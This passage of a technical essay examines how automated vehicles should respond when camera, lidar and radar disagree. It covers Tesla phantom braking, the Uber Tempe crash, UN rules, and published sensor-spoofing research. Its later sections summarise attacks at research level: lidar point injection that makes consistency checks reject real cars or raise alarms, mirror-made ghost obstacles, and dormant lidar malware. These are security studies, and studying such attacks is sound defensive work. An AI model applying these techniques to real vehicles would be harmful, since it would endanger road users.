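NHTSA investigated 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022 between February 2022 and June 29, 2026. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla, or 25,900 in total after removing duplicates. It also lists 3,547 separate vehicles, which suggests that many owners complained repeatedly. These counts don't show what share of the cars was affected, because an unknown number of drivers never reported the problem.

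The timing of the complaints shows the same effect of publicity. The agency had 99 complaints at the end of 2021 and 314 when it opened the investigation. Eleven weeks later, NHTSA (2022) put the number at 758 in a letter to Tesla. The closing document notes that complaints rose around the time of a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage.

In a typical complaint, a car on cruise control or Autopilot slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, with nothing ahead in its lane. Many drivers said this happened on fast roads in sunshine, with shadows on the pavement. NHTSA says some of the behavior in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" from radar and camera to camera alone in mid-2021. This timing supports the former employees' account, but the agency does not name the removal of radar as the cause.

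Shadows can plausibly fool a camera, as bridges can fool a radar. If the software had required radar confirmation, a radar could have contradicted a camera that mistook a shadow for an obstacle. Tesla instead released two software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted the problem. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. These counts have the same weaknesses as the earlier ones, and owners may have stopped complaining. Still, the decline fits Tesla's view that better camera software can reduce false braking without a radar.

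NHTSA closed the case because it considered the demonstrated hazard low. It had identified no collisions, the cars stayed in their lanes, and drivers typically overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. It also judged that the gap to the car behind did not shrink enough to cause a crash. If a car slows by 15 miles per hour over two seconds and the driver behind doesn't react in that time, the gap shrinks by about 7 meters, which is a small part of a normal highway gap but could be most of the gap a tailgater leaves. The agency added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

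The investigation did not cover AEB, a separate system in these cars that sounds a warning when it brakes, so it provides no evidence about how often Tesla's emergency braking activates falsely.

### Keeping the channels separate

Mobileye takes the opposite approach to Tesla's. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes one system that drives using only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each builds a complete model of the surroundings, and Mobileye tested them in separate fleets. Ordinary fusion produces only one model, with no second model that could reveal its errors.

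Mobileye says the chance of missing a critical object is the product of the two systems' chances of missing it. If each system failed once in 10,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Mobileye uses this to justify testing each system for tens of thousands of hours, instead of the hundreds of millions that its *True Redundancy* says a fused system would need. Multiplying the chances is valid only if the systems' errors are independent and the car reacts when either system detects an object, which means it also reacts to either system's false alarms.

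Mobileye acknowledges this drawback. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports that letting any of three sensors demand braking would triple unnecessary braking, as in the table above. A vote avoids that but works only for yes-or-no decisions, because two sensible steering paths have no useful majority or average. In Mobileye's alternative, called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, the primary system plans the car's path, the guardian checks it, and the fallback system's plan replaces it if the guardian rejects it. A dangerous plan gets through only if two of the three systems fail. Mobileye is also developing a radar with enough resolution to detect a stationary car under a bridge, which would address the weakness that made older radars discount such cars.

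Waymo's driverless taxis combine lidar, radar and camera data in one detailed 3D model, according to Miller in *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Electrek reports that each vehicle has six high-resolution radars. Neither account gives the rule the software follows when one sensor contradicts the others, so it's unclear from them whether a Waymo would brake for an object that only one type of sensor detected.

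### Emergency braking tests and attackers

Regulators test for both missed obstacles and false braking. According to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, the US rule for AEB requires cars to avoid hitting a test vehicle or a pedestrian dummy on a track, at speeds of up to 100 km/h. It also includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover road works, which is a harder version of the manhole problem for radar. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The United Nations rule for trucks and buses, Regulation No. 131, has included a similar parked-car test, and Regulation No. 152 for passenger cars requires manufacturers to avoid emergency braking when a driver would not expect a collision.

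These tests can expose a system that brakes for every metal object, but a few runs on a track can't show that false braking is as rare as once in 1,000 hours. They also don't cover slowdowns by cruise control, the subject of the Tesla complaints.

The US tests don't involve an attacker either. Engineers designed the production systems described here to handle faults and ordinary errors. Werling and colleagues write that BMW addressed the risks of hardware and software faults, performance limits and incomplete specifications. Mobileye's presentation lists four kinds of error, ranging from misjudging other drivers to rare software failures, and none is deliberate.

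Nassi and colleagues tested projection attacks on a production Tesla, which slowed for a projected pedestrian without radar confirmation. Requiring both sensors to detect a pedestrian before the car slows would have stopped that attack, but it would also have let an attacker with a radar spoofer such as MadRadar hide a real pedestrian. A Tesla without radar is immune to radar spoofing but has no radar measurement to check a projected image against.

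## What should a vehicle do when its sensors disagree?

A car that brakes only when its radar and camera agree keeps driving when they disagree, and a driver is there to correct any mistake. An automated vehicle may have no driver, and an alarm from a consistency check rarely shows which sensor is wrong. If the lidar detects a stopped car and the camera doesn't, the vehicle has to act before anyone knows whether the car exists. It has several options between ignoring the car and stopping in the road.

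### From a log entry to a full stop

The mildest response is to log the disagreement and drive on. This is enough when the disputed object is beside the road, or so far ahead that more data will arrive before the vehicle has to brake. The carmaker can study the logs later to find a loose sensor or a street corner where alarms are frequent. However, the standard data recorder may not save such cases. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarizes recommendations for a recorder that logs every fallback response and saves sensor data around events such as collisions. If the vehicle just drives on, the recorder might not treat the disagreement as a fallback response or an event.

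The software can also give one sensor less weight, if it has some evidence of which one is wrong, such as a third sensor or a failed physics check. Fusion software commonly weights two distance measurements by their precision:

distance = (z₁/σ₁² + z₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a frustum attack makes the lidar place a car 30 meters away, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.1 meters. Stereo cameras place it at its true distance of 20 meters, with a standard deviation of 0.5 meters. The combined distance is 29.6 meters. If the software responds to an alarm by raising the lidar's standard deviation to 0.5 meters, the combined distance is 25 meters, which is still 5 meters too far. Ignoring the lidar would give the right answer here, but if the attacker had targeted the cameras instead, ignoring the lidar would discard the only good measurement.

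When the software can't tell which sensor is wrong, it can treat the disputed object as real and plan for the worse case. In this example it would use the nearer distance, 20 meters. The drawback is that the vehicle also reacts to ghosts and false detections, as it does when either of two sensors can trigger braking.

Slowing down gives the sensors more time to settle the dispute and reduces the harm if the object is real. It can also compensate for a sensor that the software no longer trusts. If the remaining sensors are reliable up to a range R, the vehicle reacts in time t and it brakes at a rate a, the highest speed at which it can stop within that range is

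v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − a·t

With a sensing range of 40 meters, a reaction time of half a second and braking at 4 meters per second squared, a vehicle can drive at up to 16 meters per second, or 58 km/h, and still stop within the distance it can sense. That is a normal speed in a city, but a vehicle driving that slowly is a hazard on a motorway where other cars drive at 120 km/h.

Braking hard is dangerous when another car is close behind. Suppose two cars are traveling 25 meters apart at 25 meters per second. The front car brakes at 8 meters per second squared, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. The cars collide with a speed difference of 12 meters per second (43 km/h). If the front car instead brakes at 2 meters per second squared and the driver behind brakes at 4 after the same delay, the gap shrinks by only 4.5 meters.

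The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), counts 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's automated test vehicles between September 2016 and March 2018, not including the fatal crash it was investigating. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The count doesn't show how many of those test vehicles had braked needlessly.

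Handing over control works only if the driver is alert and has enough time to understand the situation. At 120 km/h, a vehicle covers 333 meters in ten seconds, so a driver can't take over in time when the sensors disagree about an object 50 meters ahead. The vehicle has to respond to the object on its own, and the driver can take over afterward.

Remote staff face the same time limit and also depend on a radio link. A UK paper from October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes, distinguishes remote driving, in which a person drives the vehicle from elsewhere, from remote assistance, in which a person supplies information while the vehicle drives itself. Assistance works well once a vehicle has stopped for a disputed object, because a person can often tell from the camera image that the road is empty. It helps less if the attacker has altered that image. The paper also suggests considering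 requirements for what a vehicle should do when expected remote help doesn't arrive.

The most drastic response is a minimal risk maneuver, which usually ends with the vehicle stopped. To reach the shoulder, the vehicle needs reliable information about the traffic beside it, which it may not have if it distrusts its sensors. Stopping in the lane requires less perception but blocks traffic, including ambulances, and exposes the passengers to a collision from behind. (An attacker may even trigger an alarm in order to cause such a stop.)

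### When braking is worth the risk

Which response is best depends on how likely the object is to be real and on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the object is real, C_false the cost of braking needlessly and C_miss the cost of hitting a real object. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_false, assuming that it prevents the collision. Not braking has an expected cost of p · C_miss. Braking is therefore the better choice when

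p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The costs in these two examples are invented, and the unit is one minor rear-end collision. On a quiet city street, a needless stop has a 1% chance of causing a minor collision, so C_false is 0.01. The disputed object may be a pedestrian, so C_miss is set at 100. The vehicle should brake if p is above 0.01%. On a motorway with a truck close behind, a needless emergency stop has a 20% chance of causing a serious crash with a cost of 50, so C_false is 10. If the object may be a stopped car and C_miss is again 100, the threshold is 9.1%.

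An alarm from a consistency check will seldom bring p below either threshold. An alarm from Shadow-Catcher, for example, multiplies the odds that an object is fake by only about 14. When attacks are rare, the object is still almost certainly real, and the vehicle should brake in both places. The alarm makes a big difference only where attacks are common. If half of all such detections were fake, an alarm would reduce p to about 6.7%. The city vehicle should still brake, but an emergency stop on the motorway would no longer be worth the risk.

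The motorway vehicle could brake gently instead. If gentle braking prevents a share s of the damage and costs C_gentle when it is unnecessary, it is better than doing nothing when

p > C_gentle / (C_gentle + s · C_miss)

With C_gentle at 0.1 and s at 0.5, this threshold is 0.2%. An emergency stop is better only when p exceeds 16.5%, because gentle braking prevents half of the damage at little risk. When p is 6.7%, the vehicle should therefore brake gently.

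A single threshold for all speeds would fail partly because the harm from a wrong decision changes with speed. A vehicle moving at walking pace does less harm if it hits someone, and its sudden stop is less likely to cause a crash behind it. The time available to decide changes even more. At 10 meters per second, a vehicle that brakes at 8 meters per second squared can stop in about 6 meters. If a disputed object is 50 meters ahead, the vehicle can collect data for another 4.4 seconds before it has to brake hard. At 28 meters per second it needs 49 meters to stop, so it has less than a tenth of a second. A threshold that suits the faster vehicle would make the slower one brake for objects that a few more scans would have ruled out.

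The least reliable number in the formula is p. Most checks output a score instead of a probability, and converting the score to a probability requires an estimate of how common attacks are, which an attacker can make wrong.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software kept changing its classification of the object, and Uber's rules for uncertain situations delayed the vehicle's response. There was no attacker, and the system reported no sensor failure.

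The vehicle was a modified Volvo SUV with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The table follows the NTSB's timeline. Most of the distances and all of the braking rates are estimates based on the recorded speeds.

| Time before impact | What the software took the object to be | Distance left | Braking needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | A vehicle, with no predicted path | 108 m | 1.8 m/s² |
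| 5.2 s | An unknown object, standing still | 100 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 3.9 s | A vehicle, driving along the next lane | 74 m | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.6 s | A bicycle, standing still | 50 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | An unknown object, standing still and partly in the lane | 28 m | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | A bicycle in the vehicle's path | 22 m | 8.4 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | A bicycle in the vehicle's path | 4 m | No longer possible |

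Radar and lidar had both detected the object more than five seconds before the impact, but whenever its label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions when predicting a new path. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles in a lane to travel along that lane. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Two successive positions would have been enough to calculate that the object was moving sideways toward the vehicle's lane, whatever its label.

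At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of an object it had classified as stationary. Herzberg was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked.

Herzberg becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before the impact, too late for the camera to have settled the matter. A consistency check that rejected any lidar object without a match in the camera image might have rejected her for the three seconds before that.

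At 1.2 seconds, the software detected an emergency, which Uber had defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 meters per second cubed. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. She had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds.

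After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. In this case braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. The vehicle hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. At the permitted rate of increase, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 meters per second squared, and by a rough calculation the vehicle would still have hit her at 30 to 35 miles per hour. The police estimated that the vehicle was capable of braking at about 9 meters per second squared on that road. If it had braked that hard immediately, it could in theory have stopped just short of her or, allowing for the time the brakes need to build up pressure, hit her much more slowly.

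Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with that braking active, and it started 1.4 seconds before the impact. In 17 of them, the vehicle avoided her because slowing down gave her time to move out of the way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic. They still show the benefit lost under Uber's rule, which withheld hard braking when braking could only reduce the harm. In the cost formula, this rule amounts to setting s to zero unless braking prevents the collision.

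Braking at 2.7 meters per second squared, far gentler than an emergency stop, would have been enough 3.9 seconds before the impact. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't avoid a collision. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

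The NTSB named the distracted operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It also found that the restrictions on emergency braking had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

### What the rules require

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, specifies who must respond when the system can't continue. *The Road to Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a white paper by the law firm Hogan Lovells, sets out the definitions. At Level 3, a person has to be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system handles the fallback itself. J3016 calls the stable, stopped state at the end of the fallback a minimal risk condition.

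The first part of ISO 23793, published in 2024, covers two basic maneuvers for stopping a vehicle, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. A vehicle that can't trust its camera to find the lane markings may be limited to a straight stop, which would take it out of its lane on a curve.

*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways and similar roads. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes and minimal risk maneuvers (UNECE, *UN R157*, 2022). When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and turns off any built-in screen the driver was using for other activities, according to UNECE.

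If the driver doesn't respond, the vehicle starts a minimal risk maneuver no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. It turns on the hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 meters per second squared. At 130 km/h, the vehicle travels more than 500 meters during the wait and the braking. It may start the maneuver immediately after a severe failure and may brake harder to avoid an imminent collision.

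UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the participating countries on July 30, and they have six months to object. It will take effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object.

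A parallel technical regulation applies under a separate agreement that includes the United States. Each country decides whether to adopt all or part of the regulation, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The new rules set out when a vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how it should do so or where it should end up, according to a proposed text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under that text, the vehicle should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, and the examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space. Manufacturers can therefore choose a response that suits the situation, but it remains unclear how much effort a vehicle must make to avoid blocking a lane.

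Bad stops may also be hard to find in the official reports. SAE, the engineering organization that publishes J3016, noted in *ADS* (2026) that manufacturers don't have to report conflicts with other traffic during the maneuver or stops in unsafe locations, and that the regulation doesn't define what makes a location unsafe.

None of this sets a threshold for distrusting a sensor. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that the drafts rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer would therefore have to decide how serious each kind of error is, set its own thresholds, and defend both choices to the authorities.

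### Suspected attacks and ordinary failures

The rules treat attacks mainly as a cybersecurity issue, separate from how the vehicle drives. Regulation No. 157 requires that cyberattacks not impair the lane-keeping system, and manufacturers show this by complying with UN Regulation No. 155, which requires them to have processes for detecting and responding to attacks but doesn't prescribe a driving maneuver. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a vehicle security company, describes the new rules as consistent with this approach.

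A UK discussion paper from September 2026, also summarized on GlobalAutoRegs, lists reasons for entering a mitigated risk condition. The list includes collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the conditions the system was designed for, and a failed handover, but not a suspected attack. The regulation itself may still include suspected attacks, and an authority might count a spoofed sensor as a fault.

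The right response can depend on whether a sensor has failed or is under attack. After a failure, stopping and waiting for help is sensible, since driving on won't repair the sensor, but a vehicle that stops during a laser attack stays within range of the laser. In the road tests by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, the vehicle that stopped for a ghost wall stood there until the attack ended.

A vehicle in that position could creep forward instead, if its other sensors detect nothing in the way. At 2 meters per second, it can stop within half a meter by braking at 4 meters per second squared. Ultrasonic sensors, like the twelve on Uber's test vehicle, have a range of about 5 meters, so they could confirm a solid wall well before the vehicle reached it.

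## Can an attacker use the alarm itself against the vehicle?

If a vehicle ignores every object that a consistency check rejects, an attacker can try to make the check reject a real car. If the vehicle instead stops whenever the check raises an alarm, the attacker only has to cause an alarm to stop it. A response that protects against one of these attacks can make the other easier.

### Making a check reject a real object

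CARLO treats echoes from behind a detected object as a sign that the object is fake, so an attacker can make CARLO reject a real car by adding false points behind it. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated this invalidation attack with 200 points, and it succeeded more than 40% of the time against real objects 50 meters away. The points can be random, so the attacker doesn't have to imitate a car.

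The attack works better at long range because a distant car returns few points. In the earlier example of a car 6 meters away, 60 of 2,000 points came from behind it. Moving another 200 behind the car raises the laser-penetration ratio from 0.03 to only 0.13. Hau and colleagues report that the average KITTI car returns 36 points at 45 to 50 meters. If an attacker moves 18 of those behind the car, the ratio is close to 0.5.

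The 40% figure is approximate for real hardware. Hallyburton and colleagues describe adding 200 points behind each object, but a lidar that keeps one echo per pulse couldn't record that many in such a small frustum.

A rejection at 50 meters is also dangerous only if it lasts. A car at 30 miles per hour can stop in about 11 meters with hard braking, so the attacker would have to keep the object hidden for almost 40 meters while the object returned more and more points. But at 25 meters per second (90 km/h), as in the earlier example of delayed braking, a half-second rejection may be enough to cause a collision.

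Hau and colleagues anticipated invalidation attacks when they designed Shadow-Catcher, and they report that it withstands up to 200 injected points. They assumed a strong attacker who knows the classifier's decision boundary and can put each point exactly where it is needed. The classifier considers only the number of clusters in the shadow and their average size, which limits what the attacker can do with a given number of points:

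clusters × average points per cluster = original points + injected points

The attacker could, for example, split 200 points in an empty shadow into 10 clusters of 20 or 20 clusters of 10. Hau and colleagues found that no combination within this limit made the classifier mistake a real object's shadow for a ghost's.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the calculation assumes a shadow without clusters. About 8% of real shadows already contained at least five, so an attacker would have to add fewer. Newer spoofers can also inject more than 200 points on some lidars. In tests by Hallyburton and colleagues, Shadow-Catcher rejected most real objects even without an invalidation attack.

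An attacker can cause an alarm far more easily than a rejection. Hau and colleagues acknowledge that a single well-placed point can trigger Shadow-Catcher's first stage, the anomaly score. In an otherwise empty shadow, that point can raise the score to 1, the maximum. If the shadow already contains nine stray points with almost no weight, three injected points are enough to trigger this stage.

The second stage would normally classify the object as real, so the vehicle would still avoid it. But the software would also flag an attack on the lidar. Hau and colleagues suggest passing Shadow-Catcher's results to passengers, operators or the driving software, but don't specify a maneuver. If a carmaker programmed the vehicle to stop for any suspected attack, one false point could stop it.

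### Stopping a vehicle with a contradiction

A poor imitation of an obstacle helps an attacker who wants to trigger the alarm, because the alarm responds to disagreement between sensors. Even false points that random pulse timing has scattered can contradict the camera image. Making the vehicle brake for a false obstacle takes a more convincing imitation. Zhang and colleagues note that the false obstacle must persist over several frames and appear close to the vehicle's path.

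*Seeing is Deceiving* used mirrors costing about $60 in total to create false lidar obstacles, which caused needless emergency braking in a test vehicle running Autoware. Checking the lidar against a camera could help if it made the vehicle disregard the obstacle. But if the vehicle responded to the disagreement by stopping, the attacker would still have forced it to stop.

No published experiment appears to have triggered a vehicle's consistency alarm to make the vehicle stop. The closest test is in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, which targeted a tactical autonomous vehicle running its production driving software. The researchers put dormant malware into a lidar with technical help from its manufacturer, then activated the malware with a light signal from about 30 meters away. In one demonstration, the lidar stopped sending data and the vehicle made an emergency stop, although its camera showed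 a clear path. The vehicle could not distinguish the attack from an ordinary sensor fault.

That stop was a response to missing data, and the attacker needed prior access to the lidar's software. The same vehicle reacted differently when the lidar kept sending false data. When the malware removed the echoes from a traffic barrel, the vehicle drove into the barrel, even though it also had a camera. When the malware added people to the point cloud, the vehicle swerved and eventually abandoned its route. Each result comes from a single demonstration, but together they suggest that a vehicle can respond cautiously to the loss of a sensor but not to a contradiction between sensors.

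An attacker can use a drone's safety response against it. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View* (2022) describes how false satellite positions can make a drone calculate that it is in a no-fly zone, which triggers an emergency landing.

### Harmless objects that stop a car

An attacker may not need to deceive any sensor. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for situations in which planning software stops or gives up a maneuver without good reason. They define good reason with planning invariants. Each invariant combines a driving scenario, limits on where nearby objects are and how they move, and the decision the planner should still make. For a vehicle following its lane, the rule is roughly

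all objects stay out of the vehicle's way → the planner does not stop

For example, boxes must be outside the lane, and pedestrians must not be walking toward it. If the planner stops anyway, it has violated the invariant.

The PlanFuzz tool searches for violations automatically. It adds objects to a simulated scene, moves any that break the limits to the nearest permitted position, and runs the planner. It then measures how close the planner's code came to the unwanted decision, keeps the scenes that came closest, and varies them further.

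Wan and colleagues tested three planners from the open-source systems Apollo and Autoware in eight kinds of driving scenario. They found nine vulnerabilities, at least one in each planner. Eight could keep a vehicle from reaching its destination, seven of them by stopping it permanently. The ninth could cause an emergency stop.

One of these came from the 0.4-meter safety margin that Apollo's planner kept from stationary objects in every situation. When objects stood just outside both edges of a lane 2.7 meters wide, the margins left 1.9 meters. Apollo's default vehicle is 2.11 meters wide, so the planner treated the empty lane as blocked. In another case, Apollo mistook bicycles parked beside an intersection for traffic waiting its turn, and the vehicle waited indefinitely.

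The researchers tested a similar weakness in Autoware with a real car. For safety, a person drove the car past a cardboard box and a trash can beside a marked lane in a parking lot. They then ran Autoware on the recorded lidar data, and it detected both objects correctly and decided to stop in every frame.

These attacks exploit cautious planning and don't involve a consistency alarm. The box is real, so the sensors can agree on where it is. Wan and colleagues left sensor attacks for later work, but a ghost object in the same place could presumably have the same effect. Their tests don't show whether commercial robotaxis have these flaws.

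Probably only one of the nine vulnerabilities was a simple programming error. The others came from overly cautious settings or rules, which are harder to fix without making the vehicle less safe. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the margins to the vehicle's speed. In the example above, reducing the margin to 0.2 meters at walking pace would leave 2.3 meters, enough for the vehicle to pass through slowly.

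### What cautious stopping costs a city

Two events in San Francisco, neither of them an attack on sensor consistency, show how disruptive cautious vehicles can be when many share the same streets.

In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the hoods of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group opposed the expansion of both services. A reporter for Mission Local followed four members on bicycles on July 8. They met at about 9:30 p.m. and reached their third and last car by 10:40.

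A cone could keep a car out of service for much longer than it took to place. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports the cars stayed stuck until a technician came to reset them. KQED reports that neither company answered questions about why the cones had this effect. The cone may have blocked a sensor, or the software may have treated it as an obstacle touching the car. Either way, the cone was a real object that anyone could remove, and the protesters didn't need to know anything about the software.

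The second event had no attacker. On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday, but so many requests arrived at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and had the cars pull over. The company doesn't say how many cars stalled or for how long, so the 7,000 crossings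 don't give a failure rate.

Stopped robotaxis also got in each other's way. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. An attacker who repeatedly triggered alarms on one busy street could cause a similar jam, because cars with the same software would probably respond the same way.

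### Would the proposed remedies work?

One remedy is to identify the faulty sensor and ignore only that one. A majority vote among camera, lidar and radar can sometimes identify it, but comparing only two sensors can't.

*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022), a paper on drones and ground robots, proposes diagnosing which sensors are under attack and limiting recovery to those. Some earlier methods replaced a sensor's readings with predictions from a model of the vehicle, but two of them failed when several sensors were under attack. Such a model can predict the vehicle's own speed or position but not whether a pedestrian is standing in the road.

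An attacker can also exploit a rule of ignoring suspect sensors. If a few false points make the vehicle ignore its lidar, the attacker has disabled the lidar without having to blind it, and the vehicle would miss any pedestrian that only the lidar had detected. A safer rule would be to stop using the lidar as evidence that the road is clear but keep braking for obstacles it detects, although the vehicle would then still brake for false ones.

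Slowing down instead of stopping limits what the attacker can gain. Suppose a vehicle stops relying on its lidar at night and its camera can reliably detect obstacles up to 20 meters away. With the same braking and reaction time as in the earlier speed calculation, it can stop within that distance from up to 10.8 meters per second, or 39 km/h. On a city street, the attacker then causes a small delay instead of blocking a lane. On a motorway, that speed is dangerous, and the vehicle would have to leave the road as soon as it safely could. In either place, it would also be more vulnerable to a projected phantom because it would have less evidence to check the camera against.

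The software could also limit how often an alarm can stop the vehicle. If each stop lasts 30 seconds and the software allows one every 10 minutes, alarms can take up at most 5% of the driving time. The limit should apply only to stops triggered by the alarm. If it also covered braking for disputed objects, an attacker could use up the allowance with false alarms and then hide a real car. Time limits can also fail. Apollo's planner had several that should have ended the wait at the intersection, but Wan and colleagues found that two parked bicycles could stop all of them from working.

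A fleet could share its alarms, so that later cars avoid a street where several others have had to stop. That would prevent a growing line of stalled robotaxis, but it would also let an attacker close the street to the whole fleet.

Remote staff can resolve many individual cases, but the power failure showed what happens when the cases arrive together. If n cars ask for help at once, each answer takes h minutes and s people are available, the last car waits about

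n · h / s

If 200 cars ask ten people for help at once and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits about 10 minutes. More staff would shorten the wait, but a company would have to pay them to be ready for an event that may happen once a year. Remote help also needs a working connection, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage disrupted cellular networks as well.

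Remote staff can respond promptly and still give the wrong answer. Wan and colleagues describe a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. The car contacted remote staff twice, which made the problem worse, and a roadside team had to come. The trip took more than 10 minutes longer than it should have.

After the power failure, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross intersections with dead traffic lights more decisively. The cars then need to ask a person for help less often, though the answers don't come any faster. This works for a blackout because Waymo can confirm it from other sources. For a disputed lidar object, the cars would need their own evidence, such as a radar measurement or a second look from closer up. If a car still needs a person's answer, it should pull over before asking, when that is safe,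 so that a long wait doesn't block the road.
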